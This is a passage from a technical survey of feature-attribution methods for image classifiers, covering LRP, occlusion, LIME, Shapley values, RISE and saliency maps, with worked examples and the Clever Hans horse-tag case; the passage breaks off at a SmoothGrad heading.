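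Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability, which covers small changes in any combination of features. This works directly for the Gaussian process. For the nearest-neighbours classifier and the support vector machine, which do not return probabilities, they fitted a second, smooth classifier to the original classifier's labels and took the gradient of that. In the digits experiment, the two classifiers disagreed on 2 per cent of the test images. The claim to cover any classifier therefore depends on a stand-in model, which is open to Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a black box.

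Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to CNNs in 2013. This method needs only the network's derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution, another early method for CNNs, maps activations backward through the layers to produce a pattern in the image. Montavon and colleagues note that deconvolution relies on the network's graph of connected layers but does not decompose the network's output, f(x), into scores.

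### The same images, two classifiers

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared a CNN with a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. The Fisher-vector classifier describes many small patches of the image, compares the descriptions with a learned vocabulary of visual patterns, and averages the results into one long vector. A support vector machine then scores the vector for each class. The CNN was trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes such as "horse", "boat" and "sofa". Both classifiers received the same test images from the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC.

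Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both the CNN and the Fisher vector classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through each stage of the calculation, but they first had to extend LRP for the Fisher vector classifier. An earlier version for similar classifiers assumed that patches contribute mostly non-negative amounts, whereas contributions in a Fisher vector can have either sign. They therefore used a different rule to assign scores to patches, then divided each patch's score evenly among its pixels, which made the heatmaps coarser than the CNN's.

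PASCAL VOC includes a box drawn around each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on context. Because the ratio compares averages per pixel, it differs from the share of relevance outside the box. If a box covers 25 of an image's 100 pixels, and each pixel scores 2 inside the box and 1 outside, the ratio is 0.5, even though 60 per cent of the relevance (75 of 125 units) lies outside.

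The table gives the results for five classes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the class above those that do not, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Class | Average precision, Fisher | Average precision, CNN | Outside–inside ratio, Fisher | Outside–inside ratio, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
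| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chair | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Across the 20 classes, the mean average precision was 60.0 for the Fisher-vector classifier and 72.1 for the CNN. The heatmaps for "boat" help explain the Fisher-vector classifier's high ratio, since most of its relevance fell on the water below the boat, while most of the CNN's fell on the boat. The ratio averages 0.43 for the Fisher-vector classifier and 0.30 for the CNN, but the CNN has the higher ratio in eight classes, including "chair", "sofa" and "person". These figures support a weaker claim than Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion that CNNs focus on the object and ignore its context.

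For "horse", the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, and the Fisher-vector classifier's ratio of 0.40 was slightly below its average. Neither figure was cause for suspicion. But in the heatmap of one horse photograph, nearly all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. Relevance was also concentrated in that corner in the average heatmap for the class. In their 2019 follow-up, Lapuschkin and colleagues report that about a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the dataset as a benchmark.

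When they then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the CNN's prediction barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

These edits matter because a heatmap alone would have been weak evidence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained CNNs to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images, on half of the images in each class, or on none. The networks trained under the first condition learned to use the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

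Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the same settings as in the 2019 study. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the watermarked area's relative importance. Whether the watermark had indicated the class during training or had been spread evenly across the classes explained at most 3 per cent. The area received high relevance even in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is.

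The tag's conspicuousness alone does not easily explain the horse images, since the CNN's heatmap of the same photograph did not highlight the tag. However, the two classifiers needed different propagation rules, which makes their heatmaps harder to compare. Removing and adding the tag provides stronger evidence and requires only the classifier's outputs. This evidence consists of individual examples, and Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how often the edits changed the prediction across the dataset.

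### What the approach gives up

A post-hoc explanation treats the classifier only as a function, so the heatmap of the horse photograph locates the tag but does not show whether the Fisher-vector classifier responds to the shapes of the letters or to a patch of fine, high-contrast texture. With Baehrens and colleagues' stand-in method, two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, however differently they work inside. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, but no such explanation was available in 2019.

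An explanation of one image also reveals little about how the classifier handles the next. A heatmap for a horse photograph without a tag can't show that the Fisher-vector classifier uses tags. Many of the photographs without tags came from show-jumping events, and there the classifier relied on the hurdles. To find such patterns, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes heatmaps for a set of images, shrinks them and groups them by similarity. It found four groups for "horse". In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two contained images with the tag, one in portrait format and the other in landscape.

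The same procedure exposed a flaw in the CNN. The network needs square images, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and for some images the CNN had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem. The "aeroplane" class also had the CNN's lowest outside–inside ratio of any class.

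## What a relevance score is

Every attribution method returns one score per feature, and a heatmap shows where those scores are high. What a high score means depends on what the method measures.

### Network, input, target and baseline

Formally, an attribution method is a function A that takes a network f, an input x with d features, a target output c and a baseline x′, and returns d real numbers:

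A(f, x, c, x′) = (R₁, R₂, …, R_d)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives almost the same definition, except that its f already stands for a single output. The network determines the function being explained and, for propagation methods, also the layers and weights. The input determines the prediction and the list of features. The target is one of the network's outputs, and once the user has chosen it, f(x) can stand for that number alone. The baseline x′ is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image, so the scores can account for the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

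Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this by replacing the single baseline with a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution can be concentrated on one black image or spread over the whole training set. Some methods, such as the plain gradient, ignore the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend a baseline at which the network's output is near zero, because the relevance scores then divide up the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's output for "elephant" is exactly zero, but relevance scores measured from that photograph might partly reflect the microscope.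 A black image and random noise both meet this requirement.

A good baseline also depends on the data and the user's purpose. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses all zeros for handwritten digits because the images' background is zero. For DNA, it uses either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. For a rejected loan application, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, such as age. Only the remaining features then differ from the baseline, so only they can receive a share of the difference in output.

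### Which output to explain

The usual target is a logit, since a probability can change through other classes alone. But a logit can also rise because of evidence that supports a competing class just as strongly. Samek and colleagues explained the class "passenger car" for an image that also contained a locomotive. With the logit as the target, both vehicles received positive scores. They then changed the target to the log-odds of the class:

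log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = s_c − log(sum of exp(s_k) over all other classes k)

The locomotive's scores became negative, because it raises the logit of "locomotive" and so lowers the probability of "passenger car".

With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. If a feature adds 3 to both logits, its score is 3 for either logit and 0 for their difference. The score of 0 matches the feature's effect on the probabilities, since softmax depends only on differences between logits. The probability itself is an awkward target when the network is confident, because its gradient is then very small. At a logit difference of 10, the probability is 0.99995 and its gradient is about 0.00005 times that of the difference.

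### Signs and pooling

A user who only wants to know how strongly each pixel mattered can take the absolute values of the signed scores, but the absolute values no longer add up to the output.

Just as adding signed scores merges the three colour channels of a pixel, it can merge pixels into regions. Montavon and colleagues define the score of a group of features I as the sum of its members' scores:

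R_I = sum of Rᵢ over all i in I

If the groups cover the whole input without overlapping, their scores add up to the same total as the original scores. Sundararajan and colleagues summed scores this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46 per cent of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3 per cent. But positive and negative scores can cancel within a region, as they can within a pixel.

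### Sensitivity and contribution

A score may describe how the output would respond if a feature changed slightly. This is its sensitivity, which Montavon and colleagues measure by the squared gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

A relevance score may be the squared partial derivative of the output f(x) with respect to a feature. These scores add up to ‖∇f(x)‖², the squared length of the gradient. A score may instead describe how much of the output comes from the feature. Such contribution scores should add up to f(x), or to f(x) − f(x′) if the output at the baseline x′ is not zero.

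The function f = 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1) shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Its gradient is (2, −1), and squaring each component gives sensitivities of 4 and 1, which sum to 5. The contributions are the two terms of the formula, 2 and −1, which sum to the output, 1. If x₁ falls to 0, its contribution falls to 0, but its sensitivity remains 4 because raising x₁ would raise the output just as quickly. Squaring also removes the sign, so the sensitivities don't show that x₂ lowers the output.

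This difference can determine whether a heatmap highlights the background. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares both kinds of score for a photograph of a scooter. Parts of the empty street have high sensitivity because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score for "scooter", but they have little to do with why the score is already high. For a car classifier, Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity as explaining what makes an image "more/less a car" and relevance as explaining what makes it a car.

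The right question depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants a better loan decision needs to know how the output would change if the input changed, while someone auditing a past decision may want to know how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

### Taylor decomposition and gradient times input

For a linear function, one can read the contributions off the formula. For a network, the Taylor expansion provides a linear approximation around a chosen point x̃:

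f(x) = f(x̃) + sum over i of ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

If x̃ is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the first term disappears. Each term of the sum belongs to one feature, so it can serve as that feature's score:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A feature gets a high score if it differs from its value at the root point and the output is sensitive to it there. The scores leave out the higher-order terms, which belong to no single feature. This omission can be serious. For example, the function f = x² has its only root at 0, where its slope is also 0, so the first-order score at x = 3 is 0 although the output is 9.

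Most functions have many root points, and the choice of root affects the scores. For f = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), every point with x₂ = 2x₁ is a root. The root (0, 0) gives scores of (2, −1), the root (0.5, 1) gives (1, 0), and the nearest root, (0.6, 1.2), gives (0.8, 0.2). Each pair adds up to 1, but x₂ counts against the output in the first, is irrelevant in the second and counts towards it in the third.

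Montavon and colleagues say that a root point should lack whatever in the image causes the positive output but otherwise stay close to the image. Such points are hard to find. Samek and colleagues warn that a search may return an adversarial example, which looks just like the original image but produces a dramatically different output. The scores would then describe differences that no person can see.

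ReLU networks without biases avoid the search. If one multiplies the input of such a network by a positive number t, every weighted sum in the first layer also grows by a factor of t. None of the sums changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on, and the factor t passes through each layer to the output:

f(tx) = t f(x)

Halving the input (1, 2) of the two-pixel network from the backpropagation example, for instance, halves its logit from 2 to 1. Since no ReLU switches along the way, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from x towards the origin. One can therefore choose x̃ = εx, where ε is a tiny positive number. The output there is εf(x), which is practically zero, and the gradient equals the gradient at x. (The origin itself won't do, because every ReLU there is exactly at its switching point.) As ε shrinks to zero, the scores become

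Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

Each relevance score here is the gradient times the input. The function is linear along the whole line, so the expansion has no higher-order terms and the scores add up to f(x) exactly.

This argument fails when a unit has a bias. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11 its output and gradient are both 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 11. The score exceeds the output by 10 because it leaves out the bias of −10. The score also jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10, although the output rises continuously from 0.

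Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that gradient times input implies a baseline of all zeros. In ResNet-18's normalised inputs, zero is a mid-grey, so a pixel of that grey always scores 0, however much the network relies on it. Even without biases, the zero root point may be too far from the image. When Montavon and colleagues applied this decomposition to a CNN that recognises handwritten digits, 38 per cent of the total relevance was negative, far more than the share of pixels that actually counted against the digit. They attribute the excess to the choice of root point.

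### Conditions for good scores

Many scores fit the definition of an attribution method, so researchers have proposed conditions, often called axioms, that good scores should meet. In the table, Rᵢ(f) is the score of feature i for network f, and a and b are any two numbers.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Linearity | Rᵢ(af + bg) = aRᵢ(f) + bRᵢ(g) |
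| Sensitivity axiom | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Rᵢ ≠ 0 |
| Null feature | If f does not depend on xᵢ, then Rᵢ = 0 |
| Symmetry | If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Rᵢ = Rⱼ |
| Implementation invariance | If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then Rᵢ(f) = Rᵢ(g) for every i |

Gradient times input violates completeness. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the score is 11, but the output is only 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Squared gradients violate linearity. The function x has a squared gradient of 1, so linearity requires x + x to have a score of 2, but the squared gradient of 2x is 4.

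Despite its name, the sensitivity axiom is one that sensitivity analysis fails. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so sensitivity analysis gives the only feature no relevance. A complete method always satisfies the axiom, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must account for the whole change in output.

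A method that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all features is complete and linear but violates the null-feature condition. If f = 2x₁ is defined on two features, this method gives half the credit to x₂, which does not affect f. A method that switches features from baseline to input in a fixed order, crediting each with the change it causes, can violate symmetry. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output stays 0 until the last feature changes. The last feature therefore gets 1 and the other two get 0, although all three are interchangeable in f.

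To show a violation of implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both have the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal, and if x₁ is smaller, neither is positive, so both outputs are 0. At (3, 1) the output is 1. DeepLIFT, the propagation method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the baseline backward through each layer. With a baseline of (0, 0), the value inside f's outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT's basic rule halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to (1.5, −0.5). In g, both the value inside the outer ReLU and the output rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions remain (2, −1).

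### Disputed conditions

Completeness and linearity are among the most disputed conditions. Consider three functions of one feature that all rise from 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. One is x/2, another is min(x, 1), and the last climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls steadily. Every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three cases. But a small increase in x would raise the output of x/2, leave that of min(x, 1) unchanged and lower that of the last. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of networks, scores from a complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing at telling such local behaviours apart. (Their version of linearity concerns functions that are sums of one-feature terms, where each feature's score must depend only on its own term.)

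Completeness can still be useful despite this result, because the result concerns how the output responds to changes, while completeness concerns how much each input contributes to the output. The same distinction weakens the sensitivity axiom as an objection to gradients. The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero at x = 2, which correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in x.

Gradients are implementation-invariant, meaning that networks computing the same function get the same scores, but many propagation methods are not. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could end with either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and that scores should not depend on which. Montavon and colleagues, who favour a propagation method, instead emphasise continuity, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. Gradient times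 input is implementation-invariant but not continuous. For max(x₁, x₂), it gives scores of (1.01, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). The case for implementation invariance is strongest for users who treat the network purely as a function. Those who want to know how a particular network arrived at its output have less reason to object if different internal calculations lead to different scores.

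The meaning of the null-feature condition depends on whether it covers the data distribution as well as the network. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) includes a version that requires a score of zero only if neither the network nor the data distribution depends on the feature. Under that version, a feature that the network ignores can still receive a nonzero score.

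### The Shapley value and its uniqueness theorem

Game theory has a theorem that appears to settle which scores are right. In a cooperative game, a function v gives the payoff v(S) that any subset S of the n players can earn together, with a payoff of 0 for the empty set. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives player i the amount

Rᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

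where |S| is the number of players in S. Equivalently, the players join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the average increase in payoff that it brings.

By the uniqueness theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the null-player condition. *The Explanation Game* (2019) states all four in terms of v. For instance, player i is null if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S.

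*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines a proof based on unanimity games, which have value 1 if everyone in a certain group takes part and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group never change the value, so the null-player condition gives them 0. Players inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and completeness makes the shares add up to 1. For example, if features are either absent (0) or present (1), the product x₁x₂x₃ is a unanimity game, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. Any other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its shares.

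In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee applied the theorem to explanations of machine-learning models under the name SHAP. They claimed that symmetry was redundant because it followed from a condition called consistency. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every subset in one model as in another, its score in the first model must not be lower. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove the claim with counterexamples, as does van Batenburg in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). One counterexample is the fixed-order method, which is consistent and complete but gives the three factors of x₁x₂x₃ unequal scores. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is unique when symmetry is restored as a condition.

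### Why the theorem does not select one method

The theorem starts from v, but a network supplies only f. ResNet-18 needs all 150,528 input numbers and has no output for a subset of them. To apply the Shapley value, the user must decide what v(S) means when the other features are absent, and the theorem does not cover that decision. Van Batenburg's example divides an image into four large blocks and paints the absent ones black. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several alternatives, including these three:

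- Give the absent features their values from a fixed baseline.
- Draw many baselines from the data and average the outputs.
- Average the output over the examples in the data that match x on every feature in S.

Sundararajan and Najmi use a function f = x₂² that ignores x₁. The data contain (1, 1) and (1, 2) about equally often, and (5, 5) very rarely. At the input (5, 5) the output is 25, and the average over the data is practically 2.5. The Shapley values are as follows, with (1, 1) as the fixed baseline.

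| Meaning of "absent" | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| Average over baselines from the data | 0 | 22.5 |
| Average over matching examples | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the last row, x₁ gets half the credit because the only example in the data with x₁ = 5 also has x₂ = 5, so knowing either feature raises the average output from 2.5 to 25. All three rows are correct Shapley values, each for a different v. The last row satisfies the null-player condition for its own v, where x₁ changes the payoff, but it violates the null-feature condition for f.

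The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. The model ignored seven of the features, but averaging over matching examples still gave them non-zero scores. With a fixed baseline, all seven scored zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make every value unique, and averaging over matching examples would then give all ten features identical scores. Such results could mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic.

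Even with a fixed baseline, the four conditions do not determine a single method when applied directly to f. Features such as pixel values are continuous, whereas players are either in or out, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods for continuous features meet all four conditions. Further conditions can narrow the choice to one method, but which one depends on the conditions added. Proportionality, for example, requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), the scores must then split the output of 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, into 180 and 36. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between the baseline and the input, gives these scores. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives 170 and 46. It satisfies a different condition, demand monotonicity, which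 requires that if f never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature does not lower its score.

### A function with a flat region

A small function, adapted from one that Shrikumar and colleagues use, provides a common test case for the different ways of computing scores:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

The function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), is a small ReLU network with biases. At the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0. At the input (1, 0.5), the features add up to 1.5, which is above the limit of 1, so the output is 1.

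The ReLU is off at the input, so the gradient is (0, 0), and gradient times input is also (0, 0). These zeros are correct as sensitivities, because the output will not change unless the sum of the inputs falls by more than 0.5, but they explain none of the output's rise from 0 to 1. A first-order Taylor decomposition at the baseline, where the gradient is (1, 1), gives scores of 1 and 0.5. Their sum of 1.5 exceeds the actual output of 1.

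Completeness requires the two features' scores to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine each score. Symmetry doesn't determine them either, because the features have different values at the input. Neither feature is null, so neither score is fixed at zero.

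## Scores computed from outputs and gradients

Attribution methods that use only a network's outputs or gradients need no special rules for its layers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applies six gradient methods and three output-only methods to CNNs and vision transformers.

The test case is min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with input (1, 0.5) and baseline (0, 0). Removing a feature means setting it to 0, so there are four possible inputs.

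| Features kept | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ only | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Both | (1, 0.5) | 1 |

A method that either keeps or removes each feature, and reads only outputs, has just these four numbers to work with.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how far the target output falls. If P is the covered patch, its score is

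R_P = f(x) − f(x with P replaced by the baseline)

The user moves the patch across the image and repeats the measurement at each position. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the method for CNNs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to find out whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. They used a grey square and measured the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strongly activated feature may therefore matter little to the prediction.

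*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a 64 × 64 pixel square and moves it 8 pixels at a time. A 224 × 224 image has 21 × 21 = 441 such positions, so one map takes 442 forward passes, including one for the uncovered image. A smaller square gives a finer map, but it may hide too little of the object to change the prediction.

In the example, removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and removing x₂ leaves it at 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0). They add up to only half of the output because x₁ fully compensates for the loss of x₂, and x₂ compensates for half the loss of x₁. At the input (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both score 0, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, covering one swan in a photograph of two may hardly change the logit, because the other swan is still visible.

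### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many regions at once and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works as follows for images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw random masks. Each mask z has one entry per superpixel, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "turn grey".
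3. Run the network on every masked image and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each masked image a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Select a small number of superpixels, such as ten, and fit a linear model g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … to the recorded outputs.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

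sum over all masks of π(z) × [f(masked image) − g(z)]²

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on are the relevance scores. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), the LIME software uses 50 superpixels and 1,000 masked images by default. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large CNN.

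The weights can change the coefficients considerably. In the example, if an input with one feature missing gets half the weight of the original and the input with both missing gets a quarter, the best-fitting coefficients are (2/3, 1/6). If all four inputs have equal weight, the coefficients are (3/4, 1/4). As the weight of incomplete inputs shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach occlusion's (1/2, 0). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically, so there is no principled reason to prefer any particular weighting between these extremes.

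A linear model also can't represent features that overlap. With equal weights, the fitted model has b₀ = 1/8 and predicts 1.125 for the original input, where the real output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the masked images and showing the user the result. This check would not detect a feature that the masks never vary. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and greying out superpixels cannot reveal that it relies on the overall tint.

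### Shapley values by sampling or regression

With a fixed baseline, the payoff v(S) in the Shapley formula is the network's output when only the features in S are present. The two features in the example can be added in either order. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output by 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, it raises the output by 0.5 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.5. Averaged over both orders, the contributions are 3/4 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂.

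An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, or about 10¹⁵ forward passes for 50 superpixels. The usual shortcut is to draw random orders, switch the features on one at a time and average each feature's gains. One order of 50 superpixels takes about 50 forward passes, so a thousand orders take about 50,000. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that with single pixels as features, one order for a 100 × 100 image takes 10,000 passes.

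Lundberg and Lee found a cheaper route through LIME's regression. If the user drops the limit on the number of features and replaces the distance-based weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

the coefficients over all masks are exactly the Shapley values. Here d is the number of features, k is the number that the mask keeps, and C(d, k) is the number of masks of that size. The resulting method is called Kernel SHAP. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a mask that keeps two has 1/8. Nearly empty images thus count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty images little weight.

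The formula gives the empty and complete masks infinite weight, so the linear model must match the network exactly at both. In the example, this requires b₀ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ = 1. The other two masks have equal weights, so the regression minimises (b₁ − 1)² + (b₂ − 0.5)². The solution is again (3/4, 1/4).

In practice, the user fits the regression to a sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee tested this in their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), on a dense decision tree over 10 features and a sparse one that used 3 of 100 features. The regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over random feature orders. They also found that LIME's exponential weights divided non-linear effects among the features differently from the Shapley weights. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several weighting schemes lead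 to recognisable coefficients, so the Shapley weights are the right choice only for a user who wants Shapley values.

### RISE

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) needs no regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's score as the average output over all random masks M that keep the pixel:

Rᵢ = average of f(x ⊙ M), given that Mᵢ = 1

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel. RISE estimates the average from N masks by weighting each mask by the network's output for the masked image, adding up the weighted masks and dividing by N times the probability of keeping a pixel. This produces a heatmap of the whole image without needing superpixels.

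Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability 1/2. They enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 pixels and cut out a 224 × 224 square at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. Masking every pixel independently would speckle the image, and such small changes can drastically alter a network's output. It would also leave an enormous number of possible masks to sample from. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older CNN, and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

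In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 predicted a cow as well as sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep. The method also works for a captioning model, with the probability of the next word as the target output.

In the example, with all four masks equally likely, x₁ scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and x₂ scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. These scores do not add up to the output. A third feature that the function ignored would still score 0.625, the average output over all masks, so a high score is not evidence that a feature contributed. Only differences between scores within one heatmap are meaningful. Subtracting 0.625 from each score gives 0.375 and 0.125, which have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the Shapley values.

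The definition of a pixel's score as an average over the masks that keep it is exact only when every mask value is zero or one. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that enlarging the grid produces values in between, so many pixels are dimmed rather than kept or removed.

### Ranking regions by greedy search

LiMA, introduced in *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), ranks the regions of an image by importance. It starts with no regions, tries adding each one, keeps the one that most improves an objective, and repeats. A region's value therefore depends on which regions are already visible, whereas RISE and Kernel SHAP average over many random combinations.

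The objective is a weighted sum of four terms. The term with the largest weight, 20, measures how closely the features of the visible regions match the target. The second, with a weight of 5, measures how much the match worsens when those regions are missing from the full image. The other two favour confident predictions (0.05) and regions that differ from one another (0.01). Chen and colleagues chose these weights from experience. The matching terms use vectors from a feature extractor as well as class scores, so LiMA may need more access to an ordinary classifier than RISE does.

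A plain greedy ranking of 49 regions requires 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 evaluations of the objective. LiMA reduces this to 805 by placing one strong region at the front of the ranking and one weak region at the back in each round. Most evaluations involve two images, one with only the chosen regions and one with everything else, so LiMA queries the model at most 1,660 times.

Greedy search does not guarantee the best subset, and an early choice affects every later one. The ranking is more informative than the scores that LiMA derives from it. The top region receives a fixed starting score, and each later region receives the previous score minus the size of its own change. If three regions change the matching terms by 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the second scores 0.4 less than the first, and the third ties with the second even though it contributed nothing.

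### Saliency maps

A saliency map is the absolute value of the gradient of the target output with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues interpret it as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. They entered boxes derived from the maps in a 2013 object localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winner, which had trained on labelled locations, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent.

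In the example, the saliency map is (0, 0). This is a case of saturation, where a feature has a large effect on the output overall but the output no longer responds to small changes in it. If a network already detects a beak with high confidence, making the beak slightly sharper may barely change the output.

### SmoothGrad

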